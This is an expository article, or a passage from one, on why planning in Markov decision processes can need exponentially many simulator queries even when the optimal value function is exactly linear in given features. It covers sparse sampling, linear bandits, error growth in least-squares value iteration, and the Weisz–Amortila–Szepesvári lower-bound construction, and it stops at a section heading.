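# Why planning can be exponentially hard when the optimal value function is linear

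## Markov decision processes, linear features and the costs of planning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. Planning means computing good actions from a model of the process. Operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to gain reward) both use MDPs. In both fields, the number of states tends to grow very quickly as a model includes more details of the situation. Richard Bellman pointed out this problem in 1957, and it is still called the curse of dimensionality.

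An old way to handle a large number of states is to summarise each one by a short list of numbers, its features, and hope that the best achievable reward from any state is a weighted sum of them. With d features, d weights then describe optimal behaviour however many states there are. But in general, no planner can find those weights, or even one good action, with effort that grows only moderately with d and the number of steps. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even when the weighted sum is exact, planning can take a number of simulator calls exponential in the smaller of d and the number of steps. In other cases few calls are enough, but computing time is the obstacle. A bound on the number of weights, the number of calls or the running time therefore need not carry over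 to the others.

### States, policies and optimal values

In a finite-horizon MDP, each episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. The model consists of a set of states, a set of A actions and, for every state-action pair (s, a), a probability distribution over the reward and the next state. The expected reward is r(s, a), and the random next state is S′. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. To simplify notation, we treat the step as part of the state, so no state belongs to two different steps.

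A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. Its value v^π(s) is the expected total reward from s to the end of the episode. Its action-value q^π(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and π chooses from then on. The best achievable values are v*(s) and q*(s, a), and, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, recall, a single deterministic policy attains them at all states at once. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

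q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[v*(S′)]

v*(s) = max over a of q*(s, a)

with v* equal to zero once the episode is over. Working from the last step back to the first, one can solve these equations state by state, a procedure known as backward induction, value iteration or simply dynamic programming.

A simple example is an MDP with H = 2 and two actions, left and right. From the start state, left gives a reward of 0.2 and always leads to state x, while right gives no reward and leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. In x, left gives 0.4 and right gives 0.1. In y, left gives 0 and right gives 1. Only the immediate reward matters at the last step, so v*(x) = 0.4 and v*(y) = 1. One step earlier, q*(start, left) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and q*(start, right) = 0 + ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 1 = 0.7. Therefore v*(start) = 0.7, and the optimal first action is right, even though its immediate reward is lower.

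The difference v*(s) − q*(s, a) is the action gap of a in s. Here left has a gap of 0.1 at the start. Over an episode, the total that a policy loses against the optimum equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, so we can judge a whole policy one decision at a time.

### What a planner does and what it costs

Backward induction visits every state, and writing down a complete policy requires an entry for each one, so both are infeasible in a large MDP. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, therefore sought only an algorithm that takes one state as input and returns one action. The literature calls such an algorithm a local or online planner.

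The planner works with a simulator, also called a generative model. It sends the simulator a state-action pair and gets back a random reward and a random next state, drawn from the distributions that the MDP assigns to that pair. Each query can depend on all earlier answers. Eventually the planner stops querying and returns an action. The agent takes that action, the real process moves to a new state, and the planner starts again there. This happens H times in an episode, so the planner follows a policy without ever writing it out in full. In the formal setting of Weisz and colleagues, the planner keeps no memory between calls. They assume this only for convenience, since their lower bound already holds for the planner's first call, when any memory would be empty.

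A planner is δ-sound for a class of MDPs if, on every MDP in the class and from every state, the expected total reward of its policy is within δ of the optimum. Its query cost is the expected number of simulator calls it makes before returning an action, in the worst case over the class and over input states. A planner can be sound even if it occasionally chooses a bad action. If each call to the planner returns an action with a gap of at least δ with probability at most ζ, Weisz and colleagues bound the total loss by Hδ + ζH(H + 1)/2, because a bad action can lose at most the remaining reward.

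Both definitions are worst-case. A lower bound on query cost means that for every sound planner there is some MDP in the class on which it makes many calls. It does not establish how the planner performs on an MDP that someone wants to solve.

Running time counts computing steps, and every query takes at least one step, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on time. The reverse does not hold, because a planner can have all the information it needs and still face a long computation. For example, a planner given the full tables of an MDP needs no queries, but backward induction still has to go through the tables. A problem that needs few queries can therefore still take exponential time. A query lower bound concerns information and holds even for a planner with unlimited computing power, but proving a time lower bound for a problem with few queries requires an assumption about which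 computations are hard.

### Planning with a simulator and nothing else

Kearns and colleagues showed that, even without features, a planner's running time can be independent of the number of states, which may be infinite. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, estimates action values recursively. At the input state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the A actions. It does the same at each of the A · C sampled next states, and continues to depth H, where it assigns every state the value zero. Going back up, it estimates an action's value as its reward plus the average estimated value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value as the maximum over its actions. It returns the action with the highest estimate at the input state.

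C need not grow with the number of possible next states, because the algorithm only has to estimate the expected value of the next state. That value is an average of a bounded quantity, so the number of samples needed to estimate it depends only on the quantity's range and the accuracy wanted. C samples can therefore be enough even when they are far too few to estimate the distribution over billions of next states. Sampling errors from different levels add up instead of multiplying, so a moderately larger C keeps the total error small enough.

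The tree has on the order of (A · C)^H nodes, and the number of queries and the running time grow with it. With two actions, C = 100 and five steps, that is 3.2 × 10^11 nodes. Kearns and colleagues worked with discounted MDPs, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1, and H is the number of steps after which the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. The same approach works for a fixed horizon.

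Classical methods make the opposite trade-off, avoiding exponential dependence on the horizon but needing more simulator calls as the number of states grows. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an algorithm that may sample every state-action pair needs at best on the order of S · A / ((1 − γ)³ε²) simulator calls, where S is the number of states and ε the accuracy. This is linear in S and only polynomial in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

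In the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the horizon H, however the planner uses the simulator. Consider a tree in which each of the A actions leads to a new state, so that a state is the list of actions taken so far. All rewards are zero except for a reward of 1 at the end of one of the A^H action sequences. A query anywhere else returns zero and gives no other information about where the reward is. To choose the right first action reliably, a planner has to find the rewarded sequence, which takes on the order of A^H queries. Kearns and colleagues gave this argument for two actions, and the RL Theory lecture notes *Online Planning* give it for any number. For 2 actions and 50 steps, the bound is about 10^15 queries.

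In both results, the number of steps is exponential in H. They match exactly only when transitions are deterministic, because C can then be 1 and plain recursion takes about A^H steps. For random transitions the extra factor C^H remains, and Kearns and colleagues left open whether it is necessary.

### What linear features offer

Features can add knowledge about the problem that the simulator does not provide. Bellman and co-authors reported in 1963 that a combination of a few well-chosen basis functions came close to the optimal value function in several large problems. Schweitzer and Seidmann (1985) used such functions to build least-squares versions of the standard dynamic programming methods, but did not analyze when these versions succeed.

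Formally, a feature map φ assigns a vector of d numbers to each state, or to each state-action pair. The optimal value function is linearly realizable if there is one fixed vector θ*, unknown to the planner, with

v*(s) = ⟨φ(s), θ*⟩ for every state s,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, that is, the weighted sum. Linear realizability of q* means the same with φ(s, a) and q*(s, a). The equality has to be exact. Where it holds only approximately, the largest error left by the best choice of weights is the misspecification.

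The two-step example above has a linear v* with d = 2. If the start state has features (1, 0.5), state x has (1, 0) and state y has (1, 1), then the weights (0.4, 0.6) give the correct optimal values of 0.7, 0.4 and 1. This saves little with three states, but the same two weights could give the optimal values of a million states with suitable features.

Some versions allow a separate weight vector for each step of the episode. This difference is minor because, as RL Theory's *Planning under $q^*$ realizability* points out, stacking the H vectors into one reduces the problem to the shared-vector version, with the dimension increasing from d to at most dH.

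A planner that knows θ* needs to look at most one step ahead. With a linear q*, it computes ⟨φ(s, a), θ*⟩ for every action in the current state and takes the action with the largest value, which requires no queries. This can still be slow when there are exponentially many actions, because finding the maximum is then an optimisation problem, and whether it can be solved quickly depends on how the feature vectors are arranged. With a linear v*, the planner has to look one step ahead. It samples each action several times, averages the reward plus ⟨φ(S′), θ*⟩, and takes the action with the highest average. Since values never exceed H, on the order of H² log(A)/ε² samples per action give an accuracy of ε. The total number of samples is A times this, which is not exponential in H.

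The difficulty of planning therefore depends on how hard it is to find θ*, or to find a good action without it. The two extremes are easy to settle. If d = 1, the single feature is q* itself up to a constant factor, and because rewards are never negative, its absolute value already ranks the actions correctly. If d equals the number of state-action pairs and each pair has its own indicator feature, every function is linear in the features, so they carry no information and the A^H bound applies unchanged. The cases left to settle are those in between, where d is much larger than 1 and much smaller than A^H.

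### One stage: the linear bandit

When H = 1, there is no next state, so q*(s, a) is the expected reward r(s, a), and each query returns that number plus noise. The planner therefore has to learn a linear function from noisy examples, a problem known as a linear bandit. Without noise, it could query at most d pairs with linearly independent feature vectors and solve for the weights. With noise, it uses least squares, and the choice of pairs matters because the fit is reliable only in directions that the data cover.

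In *RL with Linear Features*, Brantley and Kakade describe D-optimal design, the standard way to choose which pairs to sample. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ under the sampling distribution. For any compact set of feature vectors, there is a distribution on at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most d for every pair, including those never sampled. This quantity, the leverage, measures how far a feature vector extends beyond the sampled ones. After N queries with noise of size σ, the weights have an error of order σ√(d/N) in the norm defined by Σ. Multiplying by the square root of the leverage gives an error of order σd/√N in the predicted reward of every action simultaneously, up to logarithmic factors.

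About σ²d²/ε² queries are therefore enough to bring every prediction within ε of its true value, so the action with the highest prediction is at most 2ε worse than the best. With d = 10, σ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, this is roughly 10,000 queries, whether there are a million actions or 10^100.

A linear v* gives nothing comparable. Consider one state with A actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The state's optimal value is 1, which a single constant feature represents perfectly, but the planner still has to try actions until it finds the one with reward 1. Some dependence on the number of actions is therefore unavoidable under v*-realizability.

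When H is 2 or more, the planner no longer observes noisy values of q*. A query to (s, a) returns a reward and a next state S′, but q*(s, a) also includes v*(S′), which the query does not return. The planner can compute v*(S′) by planning again from S′, which leads back to the exponential recursion of sparse sampling. Or it can use its current estimate of v*(S′), but then errors in one fit enter the data for the next. The hard cases combine several steps with actions that can lead to different states. If each step has only one state, actions affect only rewards, so the problem is a series of separate linear bandits, and RL Theory notes that it stays easy even with exponentially many actions.

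### Which states the planner may query

Results also depend on how freely the planner can use the simulator. Under global access, it receives the full list of states and their features in advance and may query any of them. Under local access, it may query only states that it was given as input or that the simulator has already returned, and it sees only those states' features. A simulator can offer local access if it can save its internal state and restore it later. Online interaction is more restrictive because the algorithm can reset only to the start of an episode and must otherwise continue from whatever state its actions lead to. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) stress in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that if the start state is random, an online learner may never see the same state twice.

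(The word "local" does double duty here. A local planner returns an action for one state, and it may have either global or local access to the simulator.)

An algorithm that works with online interaction also works under local access, and one that works under local access also works under global access. A lower bound proved for global access therefore also holds for local access and online interaction. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2022) state in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* that, for any class of MDPs, planning under global access needs no more queries than planning under local access. The strongest hardness results are therefore those for global access, where planners fail even though they can inspect every feature vector before making any queries.

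### Realizability assumptions, from weak to strong

Linearity of the optimal values is one of several conditions in use. The table lists them roughly in order of strength.

| Assumption | What has to be linear in the features | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| v*-realizability | The optimal value of each state | – |
| q*-realizability | The optimal value of each state-action pair | – |
| v* and q* together | Both functions, each in its own feature map | Each of the two separately |
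| q^π-realizability | The action-values of every policy | q*-realizability |
| Linear Bellman completeness | r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of f(S′, a′)], for every linear function f | q*-realizability |
| Linear MDP | The expected reward and the probability of each next state | q^π-realizability and completeness |

All of these hold trivially when every state or pair has its own indicator feature, so they have content only if d is small.

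The conditions on v* alone and q* alone do not reduce to each other. Weisz, Szepesvári and György know of no general way to carry a result from one class to the other, and they prove their theorems for each separately. Requiring both conditions narrows the class but still constrains only optimal behaviour. The joint condition also differs somewhat from those in the later rows, which concern features of state-action pairs and do not supply state features in which v* is linear.

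q^π-realizability covers the optimal policy along with all others, so it implies q*-realizability at once. Completeness implies it by backward induction: start from the zero function after the last step, apply one step of dynamic programming at a time, and the result is linear at every stage until it arrives at q*.

In a linear MDP, the probability of moving from (s, a) to s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), ψ(s′)⟩ for some unknown vectors ψ(s′), and the expected reward is ⟨φ(s, a), θ_r⟩. For any function v of the next state, the expected reward plus the expectation of v after (s, a) equals the inner product of φ(s, a) with θ_r + Σ ψ(s′)v(s′), where the sum runs over next states, so it is linear in the features. Choosing v = v^π gives q^π-realizability, and choosing v(s′) = max over a′ of f(s′, a′) gives completeness. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) proved both implications in *Learning Near Optimal Policies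 with Low Inherent Bellman Error* and showed that neither converse holds.

They also proved that q^π-realizability and completeness are incomparable, and two small MDPs show why. In the first, the start state has two actions with identical features and no reward. They lead to two different states, each with a single action, its own feature and a reward of 1/2. The total reward is 1/2 under every policy, so all action-values are linear. But a step of dynamic programming applied to the linear function that is 1 at one successor and 0 at the other gives the two start actions the values 1 and 0. Completeness fails because the start actions have identical features, so a linear function must assign them the same value. Ke and colleagues use an example with this structure.

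Completeness can also hold when q^π-realizability fails. In this example, the two start actions are still indistinguishable, but both successor states have the same pair of actions, with the same features and the same rewards, which are linear in those features. Any linear function then has the same maximum at both successors, so completeness holds. But a policy that takes the better action in one successor and the worse action in the other gives the two start actions different values, so its action-values are not linear.

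Brantley and Kakade rank the assumptions, with completeness directly above q^π-realizability. This ranking is defensible as an order of how readily algorithms succeed, but it does not order the assumptions by logical strength. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that some papers use "linear Bellman completeness" for a different condition, in which linear functions stay linear under a dynamic programming step for each policy in some class, rather than under the maximising step. If the class contains all policies and every state has two distinct feature vectors, that condition is equivalent to the linear MDP assumption and is therefore far stronger than completeness as defined in the table.

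Adding features also affects the conditions differently. A realizable function stays realizable because the new features can be given weight zero, and the same holds for the action-values of every policy. Completeness can fail, because each new feature enlarges the set of linear functions whose images under dynamic programming must be linear, and even one irrelevant feature may produce an image that the old and new features together cannot express. Under a realizability assumption, a practitioner who is unsure which features matter can therefore include more of them and only raise d, but under completeness the extra features may remove the property the algorithm relies on.

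## How errors multiply in least-squares value iteration

Least-squares value iteration is backward induction that fits a regression at each stage instead of filling in a table. It applies the linear bandit method H times, from the last stage to the first, and each fit supplies the data for the stage before it. Weisz and colleagues proved that, whenever q* is linear, a version that uses experimental design to choose its sample points is δ-sound with about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² queries. This number does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it is exponential in H because each fit can enlarge the errors of the fit it builds on.

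### The algorithm, stage by stage

The planner starts with the function f_{H+1} = 0 and then does the following for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

1. Choose a small set of state-action pairs at stage h, with a weight for each.
2. Query each chosen pair n times. For each answer, add the reward to the largest value of f_{h+1} at the sampled next state, and average these n sums.
3. Fit a weight vector θ̂_h to the averages by weighted least squares. Let f_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ̂_h⟩, cut off at −H and H.

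Afterwards, the planner takes the action with the largest f_h in any state of stage h, without further queries.

Step 1 uses a relaxed form of the D-optimal design from the linear bandit. The D-optimal design chooses the weights that maximise the determinant of Σ. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that these weights also minimise the largest leverage, and that no weights can bring it below d. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, accept a leverage of up to 2d, which reduces the number of pairs from as many as d(d + 1)/2 to at most 4d log log d + 16. For d = 50, the upper bound falls from 1,275 pairs to 289.

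Finding the design requires no queries, but the planner has to know all the features in advance, so it needs global access. The standard algorithm takes on the order of kd² computing steps for k feature vectors. The running time can therefore depend on the number of state-action pairs, even though the number of queries does not.

### What one fit does to an error

Suppose the planner wants to fit a function μ that is linear up to a misspecification of ε, and its measurements at the chosen pairs are off by at most β. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the fitted function then differs from μ by at most

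ε + (ε + β)√(2d)

at every pair, including all those the planner never sampled.

To prove the bound, we write μ as a linear function plus a remainder of size at most ε. Least squares depends linearly on the data, so the error in the fitted weights equals the weights obtained by fitting the errors alone. If pair z has weight ρ(z) and total error e(z), the prediction for a feature vector b is off by the sum over z of ρ(z)e(z)⟨b, Σ⁻¹φ(z)⟩. Each |e(z)| is at most ε + β, so the size of this sum is at most (ε + β) times the weighted average of |⟨b, Σ⁻¹φ(z)⟩|. An average of absolute values is at most the root of the average square, and here the average square is the leverage of b, which the design keeps below 2d. The remaining ε in the bound accounts for the distance between μ and its linear part.

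The factor of order √d can occur. Suppose the planner samples the d coordinate vectors equally often and every measurement is too high by ε. Each fitted weight is then too high by ε, and the prediction for the unit vector whose entries all equal 1/√d is too high by d · ε/√d = √d · ε. Taking more samples reduces β but not ε.

A simpler choice of pairs is a barycentric spanner, a set of d pairs whose feature vectors can be combined, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to give any feature vector. Such a set always exists, but extrapolating from it can multiply an error by d, which is 50 in the example. The larger design keeps the factor at √(2d) = 10.

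### The recursion over stages

Let E_h be the largest difference between f_h and q* at stage h. In expectation, the planner's data at stage h come from the function

μ_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of f_{h+1}(S′, a′)].

Replacing f_{h+1} by q* in this formula would give q* at stage h. Taking a maximum or an expectation does not enlarge an error, so μ_h is within E_{h+1} of q*. And because q* is linear, μ_h is linear up to a misspecification of E_{h+1}. The bound for a single fit therefore applies with ε = E_{h+1}, and f_h is within E_{h+1} + (E_{h+1} + β)√(2d) of μ_h. Adding the distance from μ_h to q* gives

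E_h ≤ (2 + √(2d)) · E_{h+1} + β√(2d).

Since E_{H+1} = 0, it follows that

E_h ≤ β · ((2 + √(2d))^(H−h+1) − 1).

Here β is the sampling error, which is of order H/√n up to a logarithmic factor. The analysis has to bound this error only at the chosen pairs, because the planner draws fresh samples at each stage, after f_{h+1} is fixed.

Acting greedily on the fitted functions loses at most twice the sum of the E_h, which is at most 2H · E_1. To keep this loss below δ/2, β must be about δ/(4H(2 + √(2d))^H). The sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so n must grow with the square of the factor by which errors are enlarged. Weisz and colleagues arrive at roughly 32H⁴(2 + √(2d))^(2H)/δ² samples per pair, times a logarithm. Multiplying by the number of pairs and stages gives the bound of H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ².

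With d = 50, each stage can multiply the error by 2 + √100 = 12, so ten stages can multiply it by 12¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁰. To guarantee an error below 0.1 at the first stage, the planner must know every average to within about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Even for δ = 1, a modest target when total reward is at most 10, the bound is 10²⁷ queries. This is somewhat too low because the short formula replaces (2 + √(2d))² = 144 with 2d = 100 at each stage.

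Whether using the features reduces the number of queries depends on the number of actions. With two actions and deterministic transitions, plain recursion through the tree ignores the features and takes about 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, queries, far fewer than least-squares value iteration. With 10¹⁰⁰ actions, recursion is infeasible, but the bound for least-squares value iteration does not change. For a fixed small horizon, this bound is polynomial in d, for example of order d³/δ² when H = 2.

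### Why a linear q* does not stop the growth

If f_{h+1} equaled q*, the data at stage h would come from a linear function and the fit would have no misspecification. But f_{h+1} is only an estimate, and q*-realizability puts no condition on what one step of dynamic programming does to any linear function other than q*.

The following MDP shows that the growth is not just an artefact of a loose bound. Let d be even, and let b be the vector with entries 1/√d in the first half of the coordinates and −1/√d in the second half. Every stage has d state-action pairs whose features are the coordinate vectors, and two more whose features are b and −b. Each coordinate pair gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Pairs from the first half then lead to a state whose only action has features b, and pairs from the second half lead to a state whose only action has features −b. These two actions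 and everything after them give no reward. So q* is 1/2 for every coordinate pair and 0 for b and −b. It is linear with all weights equal to 1/2, because the entries of b sum to 0.

The optimal design samples the coordinate pairs equally. Suppose the fit at stage h + 1 predicts a small number u for b instead of 0, and therefore −u for −b. At stage h, the data are too high by u for the first half of the pairs and too low by u for the second half. The fitted weights have the same errors, whose signs match the signs in b, so the new prediction for b is off by d · u/√d = √d · u, plus new sampling noise. With d = 50, the error grows about sevenfold per stage, and it would grow by a factor of 4 × 10⁷ between stage 10 and stage 1 if predictions were not cut off at −H and H. If the pairs had different expected rewards, with equal totals in the two halves, q* would still be linear, but a choice between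 one pair from each half would depend mostly on accumulated noise.

Another planner could easily solve this MDP, since a few direct queries show that b and −b lead to no reward. The example therefore shows a weakness of least-squares value iteration but does not establish whether the problem itself is hard.

It also indicates which assumptions would help. Under linear Bellman completeness, μ_h is exactly linear, so the misspecification in each fit is zero. The recursion becomes E_h ≤ E_{h+1} + β√(2d), and errors add up instead of multiplying. Another remedy is to avoid extrapolation. If every feature vector is a weighted average of sampled ones, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, then every prediction is a weighted average of measurements, and its error is at most the largest error among them. Lin Yang and Mengdi Wang used this approach in 2019, but Lattimore and colleagues point out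 that it may require sampling many more than d pairs.

### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors

The proof that no cleverer method can avoid the factor √d in a single fit uses a fact about high-dimensional geometry. A d-dimensional space contains at most d unit vectors that are all at right angles to each other. But if their inner products only have to lie between −γ and γ, for some small γ, the space contains k such vectors whenever d is at least 8 log(k)/γ². So k can be about e^(dγ²/8), which is exponential in d.

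This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves it by drawing the vectors at random. By symmetry, the inner product of two random unit vectors has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d, and the probability that its square exceeds t/d is at most e^(−t/4) for t of at least 6. Setting t = 8 log k bounds this probability by 1/k². There are fewer than k²/2 pairs of vectors, so with probability at least 1/2, no pair has an inner product above γ.

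For γ = 1/4, this guarantees a million vectors in 1,769 dimensions. Doubling the dimension squares the number of vectors, so 3,537 dimensions are enough for 10¹².

### Hiding one good action

The simplest use of these vectors is a single state with k actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Each action's feature vector is a different one of k nearly orthogonal unit vectors, and θ is the good action's vector. The prediction for the good action is the inner product of its vector with itself, which is exactly 1. For every other action, the prediction is between −γ and γ, while the true reward is 0. The rewards are therefore linear up to a misspecification of ε = γ, whichever action is the good one.

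The features are the same wherever the good action is, so they don't help the planner find it. Querying any other action returns 0. Lattimore and colleagues show that a planner that must always find the good action needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average in the worst case, the same as trying the actions in random order.

The original construction by Du and colleagues spreads the search over many steps. It uses the two-action version of the tree behind the A^H bound, with H levels of states and one rewarded leaf among 2^(H−1). Each state i gets its own vector p_i from a nearly orthogonal set in d/2 dimensions. Its first action has the features (p_i, 0) and its second action has (0, p_i). On each level, only the state-action pair on the path to the reward has a nonzero value. If θ for the level is this pair's feature vector times its value, the prediction is exact for this pair. It is also exact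 for every pair with the other action, because their features share no nonzero coordinates with θ and their true value is 0. For the remaining pairs, the prediction is at most ε and the true value is 0.

This argument works for the value of the path under any policy, so the features are approximately linear for all policies and not just for the optimal one. Du and colleagues prove that an algorithm which returns a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 must sample a number of trajectories of order

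min(number of states, 2^H, e^(dε²/16)).

The exponential bound in H applies when ε is at least of order √(H/d). For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the construction has about 22,000 features, and the algorithm needs at least 470,000 trajectories. The bound holds even if the algorithm is given all the transitions in advance, because only the location of the reward is unknown.

### How accurate the features have to be

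Lattimore and colleagues determined where the difficulty begins in the one-state problem. For a planner that wants to be within δ of the best action, there are feature maps that force at least

½ · exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²))

queries, provided there are enough actions. Their upper bound is that 4d log log d + 16 noiseless queries are always enough if δ is greater than 2ε(1 + √(2d)). With d = 1,000, a planner that wants δ = 2ε can need more than 10¹³ queries. If it accepts a loss of about 92ε, it needs fewer than 8,000. Accuracy of the order of the misspecification is thus exponentially expensive, while √d times the misspecification is cheap to reach.

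Supervised learning has no such threshold. If the test examples come from the same distribution as the n training examples, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², so the misspecification term ε² is not multiplied by d. A planner cannot rely on this average because it takes the action with the highest prediction, and so tends to choose actions whose values the fit overestimates.

Du and colleagues took their result to mean that a good representation is not sufficient for efficient learning. They stressed that nearly any random choice of vectors produces hard features. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) argues from the same fact that an error of ε is no evidence that features are informative if random features, generated without any knowledge of the rewards, can also reach it. For k actions, random features can do this once ε√d is at least √(8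 log k), or about 10.5 for a million actions. When ε√d is very small, below 1/100 in the paper's example with a target accuracy of 1/4, the features must depend on the rewards, and an efficient algorithm exists. It repeatedly tries the action for which the weight vectors still consistent with the data give the widest range of predictions.

Van Roy and Dong accept the theorem, and their reading explains it better. An error that would be impressively small with ten features may mean nothing with ten thousand. The factor √d is also a worst case over feature maps. Lattimore and colleagues define a more specific measure for a given map and a budget of q queries: how many times larger a linear function can be on any pair than on the best-chosen q pairs. If this ratio is small, the planner can estimate all rewards without enlarging the misspecification much, whatever d is.

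In an MDP with many stages, the factors by which each stage's fit enlarges the error multiply, so the final error can be large even if each factor is small. Policy iteration avoids this multiplication when every policy's action-value function is close to linear in the features, but not when only q* is linear.

### Why exact realizability remained open

When ε = 0, the lower bound of Du and colleagues is trivial because e^(dε²/16) = 1. Choosing better vectors would not fix their construction, because to represent all k possible positions of a single reward exactly, the features must span k linearly independent functions, which requires d = k.

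One could instead change the rewards to fit the features, so that each action's reward is exactly its inner product with θ. But the small inner products, which were errors in the approximate case, would then give information about θ. An action that returned 0 before would return, say, 0.03, and d such rewards from actions with linearly independent features determine θ. Averaging removes noise in the rewards, so noise does not prevent this unless it is large compared with the inner products.

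In 2019, Du and colleagues therefore listed the case where q* is exactly linear as an open problem, whether the algorithm interacts online, has a simulator or knows all the transitions. Polynomial algorithms existed under additional assumptions, such as deterministic transitions and rewards. No one knew of a polynomial algorithm or an exponential lower bound for the general case.

RL Theory explains why the optimal values in a hard example must grow by a constant factor at each step back towards the start, much as the errors do in least-squares value iteration. At the last stage, q* is the expected reward, so the planner faces an ordinary linear bandit and can learn θ with a moderate number of queries unless the values at that stage are exponentially small in H. The first stage needs a large action gap, or a wrong choice would lose little value. The exponential lower bound of Weisz and colleagues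 uses MDPs whose optimal values grow in this way.

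## A lower bound with exponentially many actions

Weisz and colleagues answered the question about exact realizability in the negative. They proved that, for large enough d and H, every planner that is 9/128-sound on all MDPs with a linear q* makes an expected number of simulator calls of at least

min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H))

on some of these MDPs. Here Ω(d) stands for at least a fixed positive multiple of d, and likewise for 2^H. The bound holds even under global access, and even when all transitions are deterministic, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one weight vector serves every stage. In discounted MDPs, the lower bound is e^Ω(d), with no horizon term.

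The proof uses a family of MDPs with the same states and features. Each MDP has a different secret action a*, and a planner that does not find it gets almost no reward. The planner can find a* only by trying actions until it hits the right one or by inferring a* from rewards at the last stage. The first method takes a long time because there are e^Ω(d) actions, and the second because last-stage rewards are almost always zero. The two terms of the minimum correspond to how long each method takes.

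The version below bounds the inner products of the nearly orthogonal vectors by 1/5 and uses other constants that keep the arithmetic simple.

### Why the one-state example does not extend directly

In the one-state search problem, each action a has a unit vector v_a as its features, and the weight vector is v_a*. Suppose we use the same features and weights at every state of a tree with H stages. Then q*(s, a) = ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩, which is 1 for a* and between −0.2 and 0.2 for every other action. The best value in every state is therefore 1. By the Bellman equation, a wrong action before the last stage must have the reward

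r(s, a) = ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ − 1,

which lies between −1.2 and −0.8. RL Theory points out two problems with this attempt. The rewards are outside the allowed range, and because they depend linearly on v_a*, a planner can work out a* from a moderate number of them.

To hide a*, all other actions should give the same reward before the last stage, and zero is the simplest choice. The Bellman equation for a wrong action then becomes q*(s, a) = v*(s′), where s′ is the next state, so the value predicted from the features must equal the most the agent can still earn after taking that action. The rewards of wrong actions depend on a* only at the last stage, so the values have to be tiny there and grow towards the first stage.

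### The tree and the secret action

The agent has k actions, and a state at stage h is the list of the h − 1 different actions taken so far. The start state is the empty list. Taking a new action a in state s adds a to the list, which gives the state written sa. Repeating an action from the list leads to a game-over state, where all remaining rewards are zero. Each stage has one game-over state.

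The secret action a* also ends the game, but it gives a reward first. This reward is as large as the total reward the agent could still have collected, so the agent should take a* immediately. Every other action gives zero reward before the last stage. At the last stage, a wrong action that is not a repeat gives a reward of 1 with a very small probability, at most ε, and otherwise 0.

The agent can never reach a list that contains a*, because taking a* ends the game. A planner with global access can still query such lists. Weisz and colleagues require linearity only at states the agent can reach from the start, so the rewards at these lists can all be zero, and querying them then gives no information about a*.

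We can also make the optimal value function linear at every state by giving the unreachable lists whatever rewards the Bellman equation requires. With the features below, these rewards also lie between 0 and 1. A single query could then test every action on the list, up to H of them, instead of one, which weakens the bound on the search by at most a factor of H.

### The features

The vectors v_a have d − 1 coordinates, length 1 and pairwise inner products between −1/5 and 1/5. As in the one-state problem, there can be exponentially many of them. For an action a that is not yet on the list s, at stage h, the features are

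φ(s, a) = 2^(H−h) · (0.6, σ(s, a) · v_a),

and the weight vector is

θ* = ε · (1, v_a*).

Repeated actions and all actions in game-over states have the zero vector as their features. The features therefore predict the value

q(s, a) = ε · 2^(H−h) · (0.6 + σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩)

for an action that is not a repeat. The first coordinate, 0.6 · 2^(H−h), is an offset that depends only on the stage. The number σ(s, a) rescales the action's vector depending on which actions came before. It is 1 for every action at the start state, and further down the tree it follows the rule

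σ(sa, a′) = 0.6 + 2 · σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a′⟩

for each action a′ not on the list sa. If σ(s, a) is at most 1, the second term lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so σ(sa, a′) lies between 0.2 and 1. By induction, σ stays in this range throughout the tree.

The formula for q also determines the rewards that the tree did not specify. In state s, the action a* gives a reward of ε · 2^(H−h) · (0.6 + σ(s, a*)). At the last stage, a wrong action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε · (0.6 + σ(s, a) · ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩), which is between 0.4ε and 0.8ε. Since a* gives a reward of 1.6 · ε · 2^(H−1) at the start, ε can be of order 2^(−H) without any reward exceeding 1.

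### Checking the Bellman equation

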